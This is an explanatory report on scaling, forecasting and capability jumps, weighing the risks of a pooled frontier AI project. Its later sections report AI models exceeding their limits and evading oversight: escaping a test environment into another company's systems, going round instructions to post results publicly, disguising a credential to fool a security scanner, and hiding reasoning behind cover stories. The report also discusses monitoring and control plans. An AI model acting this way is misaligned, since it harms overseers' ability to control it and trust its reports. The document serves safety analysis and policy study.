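The models differed partly in how well they handled the answer format, which is not a dangerous ability. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues later studied what changes inside a model when it acquires a skill. Their paper, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), examined ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using checkpoints from the open Pythia models. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once. Every run at the two largest sizes learned to do it, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds.

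The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The model's attention patterns changed at the same time (attention determines which earlier tokens a prediction draws on). When the researchers copied the new patterns from 16 attention heads into the checkpoint from just before the jump, this alone produced most of the improvement. This is good evidence that some jumps reflect a real change in the model.

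If skills depend partly on luck, the number of models trained matters as well as their size. Suppose a skill has a 30% chance of appearing in a model of a certain size. Five developers who each train one such model have an 83% chance of seeing the skill at least once, compared with 30% for a single project that trains one. The 83% figure assumes the five chances are independent, which they wouldn't fully be, since developers borrow each other's methods and use much of the same public text. It is also uncertain whether luck matters as much in frontier models, which are around a thousand times larger than the largest in these experiments. Zhao and colleagues considered it too expensive to train large models from scratch with many seeds.

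### Forecasting a skill across a tenfold gap

Loss is the easiest quantity to forecast. *Predictable Scale* (2025) presents a formula called Farseer, which predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.47%, even though the model was more than an order of magnitude beyond the runs used to fit the formula. An error of that size would be large for a project at today's frontier, because ten times Grok 4's compute is predicted to reduce loss by only about 1%.

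Benchmark scores are harder to forecast, but over short distances researchers now do it fairly well. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted a formula that goes straight from compute to accuracy:

−log Q = A/C^α

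Q is accuracy after a correction for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2 percentage points, ranging from half a point on easy science questions to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Predicting a loss measure from compute and then accuracy from that measure gave errors about three times as large, because mistakes in the first stage carried over into the second.

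Forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they reach. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an attempt to predict a 7-billion-parameter model's final scores from about the first eighteenth of its training steps. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, a curve based on loss fitted the early data well but overshot the final score by about 9 points. A curve based on task-specific measures missed by 0.3 points.

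Forecasts of a model's performance may stop being useful when it has more than about a hundred times the compute of the largest model they are based on. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to predict the largest Pythia model's performance on GSM8K using only models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful if at least one of those models had about a hundredth of the target's compute or more. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. But Krajewski and colleagues report that OpenAI once predicted GPT-4's average success on a set of coding problems from models with as little as a thousandth of its compute, although results on individual problems were less orderly.

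A pooled project that planned a tenfold step could therefore expect to predict its scores on familiar benchmarks to within several points. Berg and Ho describe a project with 240 to 400 times Grok 4's compute. Most of these methods would not work over a step that large unless the project first trained models of intermediate size.

These forecasts also depend on smaller models showing some measurable skill. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They found that extrapolation became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed from task to task. The method therefore works best for skills that models already partly have. It is of little use for predicting a skill that is still at chance, and it can't predict one that nobody has written a test for. All of these studies also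 concern pretrained models, and post-training can change scores a great deal.

### When a modest gain crosses a threshold

A skill that improves smoothly can still have sudden effects, because people start to rely on it only once it is good enough or cheap enough. Suppose an automated attempt to break into a computer system costs $1,000, and a successful one is worth $10,000 to the attacker. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, the attacker loses an average of $500 per attempt. If the success rate rises to 15%, which would look like an unremarkable ten-point gain on a chart of benchmark scores, the attacker makes an average profit of $500 per attempt and can run thousands of attempts at once.

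Something like this happened in software security in 2026, although defenders benefited first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model that the company announced in April, found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within the first weeks of a defensive project. Repairing flaws then replaced finding them as the slow part of the work.

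*My picture of the present in AI*, written just before that announcement, gave a 60% chance that within six months an AI system could build a strong attack on at least one of the ten most important consumer programs, with no human help and $1 million of computing per target. For the January 2026 versions of those programs, it gave an 80% chance. The second estimate is higher because earlier models would help defenders fix the newer versions in the meantime.

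Intermediate models can thus give warning and also let defenders fix the easier flaws before a stronger model arrives, which raises the skill an attacker needs. If a pooled run skipped those models, defenders would not have hardened their software in this way before its model arrived. That model might also be well past the skill needed for an attack, so its attacks could be cheap and reliable from the start, whereas the first capable model in a series of small steps will probably succeed rarely and at high cost.

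### AI that speeds up AI research

One threshold, the ability to do AI research, could affect all the others. AI models already do part of this research, and better models do more of it. If that makes training methods improve faster, the next model comes sooner or is stronger, and it speeds up research further. A capability jump would then also speed up later progress. Taken to its end, this process leads to what Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help.

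How far the process goes depends on how large each gain is relative to the one before. If an initial jump is worth 10 ECI points and each round of faster research adds half as much as the round before, the total approaches 20 points. If each round adds only a fifth as much, the total approaches 12.5 points. If each round adds at least as much as the last, progress continues until something else limits it. Nobody has measured this ratio directly, but there is evidence about the factors that determine it.

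Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company also tests how much each new model can speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

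Choosing what to try is harder for the models. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked several models to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's proposal to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the best model from November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic picked moments when its researchers had done badly, the result is better evidence that the models improved than that they beat researchers in general.

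The main reply is that research needs chips and time as well as labour, because new ideas have to be tested by training models, however fast an AI can write the code. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that in April 2026 AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive, but made AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. At the higher figure, a year of progress takes ten months. Much of the gain disappears because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better methods, and better methods are only one source of progress.

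Anthropic's own figures look much larger. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower and accepts that the supply of chips and electricity could hold back progress. The post's author adds that people now take on many tasks they would never have attempted without AI, so comparing their work with doing the same tasks by hand exaggerates the benefit.

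Suppose the figure of four is right. In the simple model Tadepalli used, which combines research labour and research compute, quadrupling labour while keeping compute fixed makes algorithms improve about 2.1 times as fast. Scarce compute therefore reduces the gain substantially but does not eliminate it.

This reply is weaker against a pooled project than against a single company, because pooling supplies the scarce input. The same model gives progress about 3.8 times as fast for a project with four times the labour and 3.5 times the compute of the largest developer. However, if one training run occupied nearly all of the project's chips for 100 days, few would be left for experiments, and research would slow down until the run finished.

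## Which past models jumped ahead of the trend, and was compute the cause?

If the conversion from compute to capability is about right, a training run with ten times the compute should score 9 or 10 ECI points higher. Models released since 2023 offer a rough test. Because capability rises over time anyway, the test should measure how far each model scored above the level expected from earlier progress by its release date.

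Developers seldom publish training compute, so it is hard to tell whether compute caused a jump, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published a useful substitute, their models' pretraining losses. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on 22 November to support a proposal that developers agree on limits to loss. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's losses on 4 December. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data.

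Kaplan also scored Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the numbers behind his charts. Anthropic tested Claude models in the best internal setup and OpenAI's models in the public one, so the comparison somewhat favours Claude.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI's series begins with a large fall in loss, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-4 used roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier, so compute probably caused much of the fall. After that, the loss barely moved for almost three years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and GPT-4.5 was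 the one clear exception in between.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It never published the model's training compute, but outside estimates commonly put it at about ten times GPT-4's. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for training models, reported that the GPT-4.5 team treated loss as its main measure of progress, reasoning that even a small improvement in loss can greatly change a model's behaviour.

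GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.876, which is 0.034 below GPT-4's and a smaller drop than the Chinchilla law predicts for ten times the compute. OpenAI's newest internal model has since reached 0.732 on the same test, so the irreducible part of the loss can't be higher than 0.732, and GPT-4's reducible loss must have been at least 0.178. Ten times the compute should have removed 30–34% of that, or at least 0.053. The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the company did not correct for the change, the measured drop understates GPT-4.5's improvement.

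GPT-4.5 was about as capable as expected from a run that scales only pretraining. It scored 137 on the AECI, ten points more than GPT-4o had scored nine months earlier. Models without reasoning were gaining about 6 points a year, so the trend accounts for about half of that increase. GPT-4.5's lead over the trend is smaller when measured from the best non-reasoning model from any company. Claude 3.6 Sonnet had scored 133 in October 2024, and the usual rate would have brought the record to 135 by February 2025. GPT-4.5 therefore beat the trend for non-reasoning models by 2 to 5 points, close to the 4 points estimated earlier for a run with ten times the compute and no extra post-training.

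GPT-4.5 still looked unimpressive on release because OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.5 two months earlier. In April 2025, o3 reached 149, although its pretraining loss of 0.902 was clearly worse than GPT-4.5's.

The result is weak evidence about a pooled project, though. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its larger pretrained model, without the reasoning training that made o1 and o3 strong, and a pooled project would presumably combine larger pretraining with reasoning training. GPT-4.5 gives an idea of how much more pretraining compute improved a model by itself in 2025, but the gain could be larger for a model that then learns to reason.

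### The first reasoning models

The largest jump in the data is o1's. In the seven months between GPT-4o and o1, the AECI score rose by 15.5 points, when the old trend would have added about 3.5. The other 12 points equal two years of progress at the old rate. Both models have the same loss, 0.904, so OpenAI seems to have started from a pretrained model no better than before. Reinforcement learning then turned it into a reasoning model.

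Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of about 0.279 but scored 130, 133 and 140. Most of the gain came with 3.7 Sonnet, the first of the three that could reason at length.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the break was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to scores up to a given date, including a single straight line, an exponential curve, and separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning, then checked which best predicted later scores.

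Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data best on three of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a separate index of maths benchmarks, and the time horizons published by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On some measures, other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so it is less certain how much progress sped up than that it did.

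The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML test, showed no break. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, but also notes that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures, which did show a break, rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so other abilities may have jumped less.

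Compute was part of the cause. Reasoning models use more of it on every answer, and reinforcement learning needs it too. Epoch AI points out that all these changes came within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. But a new method started these changes, and other companies soon had it. By March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a record ECI score of 144.6.

### Claude Mythos Preview

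Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a jump that came from a larger model. When Anthropic announced it in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations for the defensive project described earlier, so that they could repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the step from the previous model at more than eight months of progress in two months.

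Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 after announcing Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the same line. If Anthropic had found a method that improved everything it trained, Opus 4.7 should have jumped as well. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, so size is a natural explanation, and larger models normally take more compute to train. By the conversion used earlier, 5.8 points is about the gain from four times the compute.

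The loss figures don't settle whether Mythos Preview's pretraining was a jump. Its loss was 0.250, and a straight line through Claude 1 (0.313, in March 2023) and Claude 3 Opus (0.295, in February 2024) gives 0.252 for April 2026. By this crude measure its pretraining was on trend, but Anthropic might have been behind the trend just before and caught up in one step. Loss figures for the 2025 Opus models would help show whether that happened, but the published figures leave them out.

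Progress at Anthropic also stayed fast afterwards, which a one-time increase in size would not explain. In a November 2026 report on the company's research, METR found a steeper trend of about 29 AECI points a year. In a LessWrong thread, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. The AECI scores of released models are consistent with this gentler slope, rising from 169.9 for Fable 5 in June to 179.4 for Fable 5.2 in November, or about 23 points a year.

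Neither of the two main explanations for the faster slope relies on a larger supply of compute. METR's best guess, according to Davidson (2026) in *Updates from METR report*, is that AI caused most of the speedup by helping with research. Progress at Anthropic became roughly twice as fast while growth in its training compute did not speed up. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning to work a year later than OpenAI did. If AI assistance were a separate cause, the frontier should by now be moving about four times as fast as in 2023, but each company has sped up only once, by a factor of about two.

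### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) describes it as the company's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. If those chips were only as fast as H100s and ran for 100 days at 40% efficiency, they performed about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in the common 16-bit number format, somewhat fewer than Grok 4's total. Using a lower-precision format would double that figure, and newer chips could have done several times as many operations. But compute growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ operations by that September, so Astra probably didn't use more compute than the trend predicted.

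Epoch AI gave Astra an ECI score of 169. The record in March was just under 159, and the trend of 14 points a year would have raised it to about 166 by September, so Astra was roughly three months ahead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so compute was not the only cause of even this small lead.

Two months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, a gain of 5 points. The normal rate would have added 2 or 3, so Fable 5.2 was about two months ahead of the trend. That lead is within measurement error, since Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for earlier record holders were around four to six points wide. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was also close behind, scoring 176.4 on the AECI that same month, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

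Grok 4's training run is still the largest on public record, but the model never held the ECI record. It came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI's list of record holders goes straight from o3-pro in June to GPT-5 in August.

### The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026

OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for three years, then began to drop with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, fitted two joined lines to the released models. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. METR now estimates that loss fell four to ten times faster after the change than before it, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

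GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and OpenAI's unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Getting from 0.732 to 0.70 would take OpenAI about a year and a half at the old rate, but takes about ten weeks at the new one.

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a break in early 2026, though benchmark scores should have sped up too if loss measures intelligence. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers proposed what METR calls a possible explanation. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a benchmark score also depends on how well the model uses many tokens of reasoning to reach its answer. On this view, OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 models improved mainly at using their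 tokens, and its 2026 models improved more in raw prediction, so overall capability could grow steadily even though the two parts did not. The explanation would also cover o1, whose loss was the same as GPT-4o's.

gw attributes the rapid improvement in prediction to the stored-up research mentioned earlier. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and around March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, said brought that research together. The failed attempts had also left the company with compute it had no good use for. Outsiders think the largest runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave room for one or two larger runs, perhaps overlapping. gw considers this the best explanation so far but doesn't insist that it is true.

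This would be a small overhang, and the closest recorded case to the sudden jump people fear from a pooled project. It is hard to say how much of the fall came from compute and how much from research. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wishes for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI has not published one.

A rough calculation leaves open whether larger training runs helped lower the loss from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. Under the corrected Chinchilla exponent, that drop takes an elevenfold increase in effective compute if the irreducible loss of OpenAI's test is 0.5, and a 34-fold increase if it is 0.6. Two years of better methods, at sixfold a year, would supply a factor of 36 without any larger run. Some of that sixfold comes from post-training, which doesn't affect loss, so larger runs probably did contribute, but better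 methods alone could still explain the drop.

### Whether the break is real

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

The tokenizer changed in 2024, with GPT-4o, so that change can't have caused a bend in 2026. But it could have made the earlier trend look too flat. The new tokenizer cuts text into fewer, longer pieces, which are harder to predict, and this would have hidden some of the real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Correcting for this would make the earlier trend steeper and the change of pace smaller than sevenfold.

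The choice of test data is a more serious concern. OpenAI tests its models on code, and developers now train on more code than they used to, so a model could get better at predicting code without getting better at predicting everything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and his conclusions did not depend on which one he used. This counts against the concern, though companies such as OpenAI may choose their training data differently.

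Anthropic's curve only partly supports a general break. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The faster fall appears only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Among released models, loss fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 in November, which is about 0.022 a year and close to the pace from Claude 1 to Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI's break is probably real, but it looks more like one company catching up than a change in the whole field.

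### Anthropic's unreleased models and small training runs

Kaplan's charts include three internal models. The table sets them beside Anthropic's recent releases.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
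| Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The internal models gained 10.5 points in three months, which would have taken nine months at 14 points a year. The newest one is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the best public Claude model. Kaplan confirms that the internal model with the lowest loss is also the most capable one Anthropic uses in-house.

Models with lower loss tend to score higher across the whole table, but the pattern doesn't always hold from one row to the next. The August internal model scored 3.6 points lower than Fable 5.2 at nearly the same loss, and it scored lower than Opus 5.5 despite having lower loss. Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 by 4.7 points with almost no change in loss. Each of these gaps is about as large as Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra on the public index, so post-training alone can decide which model holds the record.

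Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took far less. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding that amount in a single run. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

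The disclosure covers most of the released models and none of the internal ones. Mythos Preview and the model from November could be exceptions. Even so, several Anthropic models are far more capable than Grok 4 and used at most a fifth of its compute.

The earlier conversion split a thirtyfold yearly growth in effective compute into fivefold from larger runs and sixfold from better methods. If a company keeps up with the frontier without growing its runs, the whole thirtyfold must come from methods. That is five times the central estimate for methods, though still within the range of 1 to 50 that the Llama models gave. Alternatively, each tenfold increase in compute may add fewer than 9 points, which would mean the earlier conversion overestimated what compute is worth.

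Ivanov's data allow a similar split between pretraining and everything after it. He predicted each open model's ECI score from its loss and release date. At equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half of the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained overall. So about half of the progress among open models from January 2025 to July 2026 came without better pretraining. He is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies.

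### How often a compute step produced a jump

The table lists the cases since late 2024. The last column gives each model's lead over the previous trend on the ECI or AECI, in months of progress at the rate before that model.

| Model | What is known about compute | Lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Same pretraining loss as GPT-4o | About 24 months |
| GPT-4.5 | About 10 times GPT-4, by outside estimates | None overall, 4–10 months among models without reasoning |
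| Grok 4 | Largest run on public record | None |
| Mythos Preview | Undisclosed, but a larger model family | About 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's largest run | About 3 months |
| Fable 5.2 | Undisclosed | About 2 months |

GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra were all unusually large runs, but none moved the frontier more than about three months ahead of the trend. The only jump of more than a year came from a new training method. Mythos Preview is the only model here that was both larger and a clear jump, but its training compute isn't public, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how much its size contributed. On this record, watching for new training methods would have been a better way to predict jumps than watching for large runs.

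Past models are much less informative about a run far above the compute trend, because no developer seems to have tried one. If record runs had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4's level, they would have used about 22 times its compute by the time GPT-4.5 came out almost two years later, but GPT-4.5 used only about ten times as much. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4 and used 24 times its compute, while the same growth would have given a factor of 43. None of these cases tested what would happen if a pooled project trained a model with ten times the compute of any before it, within months of the last record and with the best methods of several companies.

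## What warning do intermediate models provide?

A pooled project that skipped intermediate models would lose whatever warning they would have provided. By the earlier estimates, four other record-setting models came out over a tenfold increase in training compute, and nine over a hundredfold increase. The test scores of such models can approach a level that developers consider dangerous. The models can also fail in real use, or misbehave in ways that researchers can study before a stronger model does the same. Because they arrive one after another, other people have time to adapt.

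### Test scores that approach a danger level

To use tests as a warning, a developer works out how someone could do serious harm with a model, for instance by breaking into a power company's computers. It then writes tasks that need the same skills and decides what score would indicate that a model is dangerous without safeguards. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind does this. They suggest forecasting when a model will reach that score, so that the safeguards are ready by then.

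Results of this kind helped change OpenAI's rules in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's best models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards, but it expected that they soon would. OpenAI had previously relied partly on its models' weakness to justify releasing them. It now planned to design safeguards in advance, which takes more coordination across the company than measuring capabilities does.

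How much warning a test gives depends on how much more capable the next model is. At the usual 14 ECI points a year, a model 7 points short of a danger level gives roughly six months' notice if developers continue in small steps. A run with ten times the compute would add 9 or 10 points at once, so the next finished model would already be past the danger level, even though the last test before the run showed a 7-point margin.

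### Failures in real use

Tests cover only the situations people thought of, and they are too small to catch rare failures. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks. A 1,000-task test has a 1% chance of catching it, and a 10,000-task staff trial has a 10% chance. A product that handles ten million tasks a day will produce about 100 cases a day.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026), OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills and had loosened their safeguards for the test.

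OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, about as large as its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. Many copies of the model were working on separate tasks, some of which may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the copies discussed with each other were among those 198. The copies shared discoveries through an improvised channel, and some looked for answers on other companies' servers. Most of them already had the right answer but kept going because they thought the grader would require more than it did.

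OpenAI locked away the research model and delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs. It tightened the isolation of its test environments, restricted their internet access and put more compute into monitoring models' written reasoning. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated independently and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

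OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It did fairly little harm, since the intruders obtained only limited private data, but a much stronger model that behaved the same way could have done more.

### Misbehaviour that researchers can study

If a model misbehaves and leaves a clear record, researchers can recreate the situation, change the training or the safeguards, and see whether the behaviour stops. The fix may also help with a stronger model if that model would misbehave for similar reasons.

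In 2026, OpenAI let its staff make limited use of a model that can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results on a public website as well. In another case, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and wrote openly in its reasoning that this was the purpose. OpenAI's existing tests had not detected any of this behaviour.

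OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that the model tended to forget instructions during long sessions, and trained it to remember them. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of harmless-looking steps can be harmful. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI then gave staff limited access again.

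Reading a model's reasoning works best when the model is bad at hiding what it does. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company often has to supervise in training, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining also makes them much smarter even when they write down no reasoning. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing unnamed sources, that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story.

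The effect of better pretraining is a particular problem for a pooled project, because a very large pretraining run would strengthen that effect. The project's first new model could be harder to monitor than any before it, and researchers would have had no slightly weaker model to practise on.

### Time to adapt

When capability grows in steps, people who never see a test result also benefit. In 2026, early access to Claude Mythos Preview gave software defenders more time. In September, Pachocki described a "narrow window" for using the best available models to secure critical systems. This window lasts from the first model that can find the flaws until attackers get one as good. OpenAI expected many other developers' models, including open ones, to soon match the skills seen in the Hugging Face incident.

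Lawmakers need longer to prepare, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains how predictable scaling has helped them. Regulators can see which companies are gathering large amounts of compute, use scaling laws to roughly estimate what the next model will do, and prepare for it. The EU's AI Act builds on this by presuming that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk.

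Then reasoning models improved without larger pretraining runs, and developers began turning models into agents that act on their own. The Act refers to models but not agents, so its wording already looked dated. By January 2025 the drafters of its code of practice were trying to address the omission. They could see the problem because early, still fairly weak versions of the new systems were already public.

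### Why Google DeepMind's plan needs gradual progress

Google DeepMind's plan for safe AI depends on what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, the assumption that general capability grows fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, research effort and data, with no large jumps relative to these inputs. The assumption doesn't limit how much capability can grow in a year. If AI systems take over AI research, capability could rise sharply within months and still count as continuous, because research effort would have risen sharply too.

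The plan needs this because it works by trial and correction. Developers test their safeguards on current models, learn which of their beliefs were wrong, and fix the problems before the next model. They prepare only for abilities that could plausibly appear within the next few steps of scaling, and leave safeguards against an arbitrarily capable AI for later. For example, they would strengthen the isolation of test environments before models become able to copy themselves out.

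Shah and colleagues can accept an unexpected jump in capability if it doesn't take a model from complete failure at a task to reliable success. Jumps must also be rare enough for developers to deal with them, and confined to narrow skills, so that the model's other weaknesses still prevent it from doing serious harm.

They offer four kinds of evidence that progress meets these conditions:

- Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are trying to improve. Progress is then the sum of many separate advances, and a breakthrough in one area soon runs into bottlenecks elsewhere. A search by Grace and colleagues did find several jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress, but the search was so extensive that the rate is still low.
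- Broad averages have been fairly predictable. In one study they cite, by Owen, forecasts of overall benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute were off by at most 20 percentage points.
- Single tasks are less orderly, but scores almost never leap from chance to above 90%. Shah and colleagues found only a few examples, and describe two: GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems, and GPT-4 on a task that its designers chose to mislead language models.
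- Specific theories of how a future jump might happen look weak to them. They take most seriously the idea that reasoning might become coherent enough at some point to unlock many abilities at once. But thresholds exist in other technologies too, and jumps are still rare there.

Both dramatic leaps came with a roughly tenfold increase in training compute. Shah and colleagues find this reassuring because developers seldom take such large steps, and measurements at smaller increments might have shown a smooth rise. But it is worrying for a pooled project, which people fear would take a tenfold step.

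The assumption that capability grows smoothly when inputs grow gradually can be correct without ruling out a sudden jump here, because pooling would make one input jump. The argument that progress is smooth because it combines many separate advances doesn't help much either. Independent surprises in different areas tend to average out, but a large increase in compute improves most areas at once.

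A tenfold run would probably pass their test of size but not their test of breadth. By the earlier estimate, it would raise a 1% success rate to about 32%, which is still far from reliable. A hundredfold run would make the time horizon about seventeen times as long, which by the same arithmetic would raise a 1% success rate to 76% (0.01^(1/17) ≈ 0.76) and a 12% rate to 88%. In either case, the gain would extend far beyond one narrow skill.

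If progress turned out to be unpredictable, Shah and colleagues think developers would need wider safety margins. A company can respond to an occasional surprise with an emergency effort, but this is too expensive as a general strategy. In the extreme case, no one could afford adequate protection. Shah and colleagues give the example of a single step from today's chatbots to an AI that makes all human work economically obsolete, which they think would very likely involve some major problem that nobody had foreseen.

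### OpenAI's case for gradual deployment

OpenAI made a similar argument two years earlier in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). The company said most expert forecasts about AI had been wrong, so it thought it better to release successively stronger systems and learn from each than to plan without that experience. It argued that this would give people and institutions time to understand the technology and regulate it while the stakes were still low, and would reduce the number of situations in which developers had only "one shot to get it right".

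The company wrote that the balance between the benefits and risks of releasing models could shift if releases helped malicious users too much or accelerated an unsafe race, and that it would then change its plans significantly. It also thought the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows.

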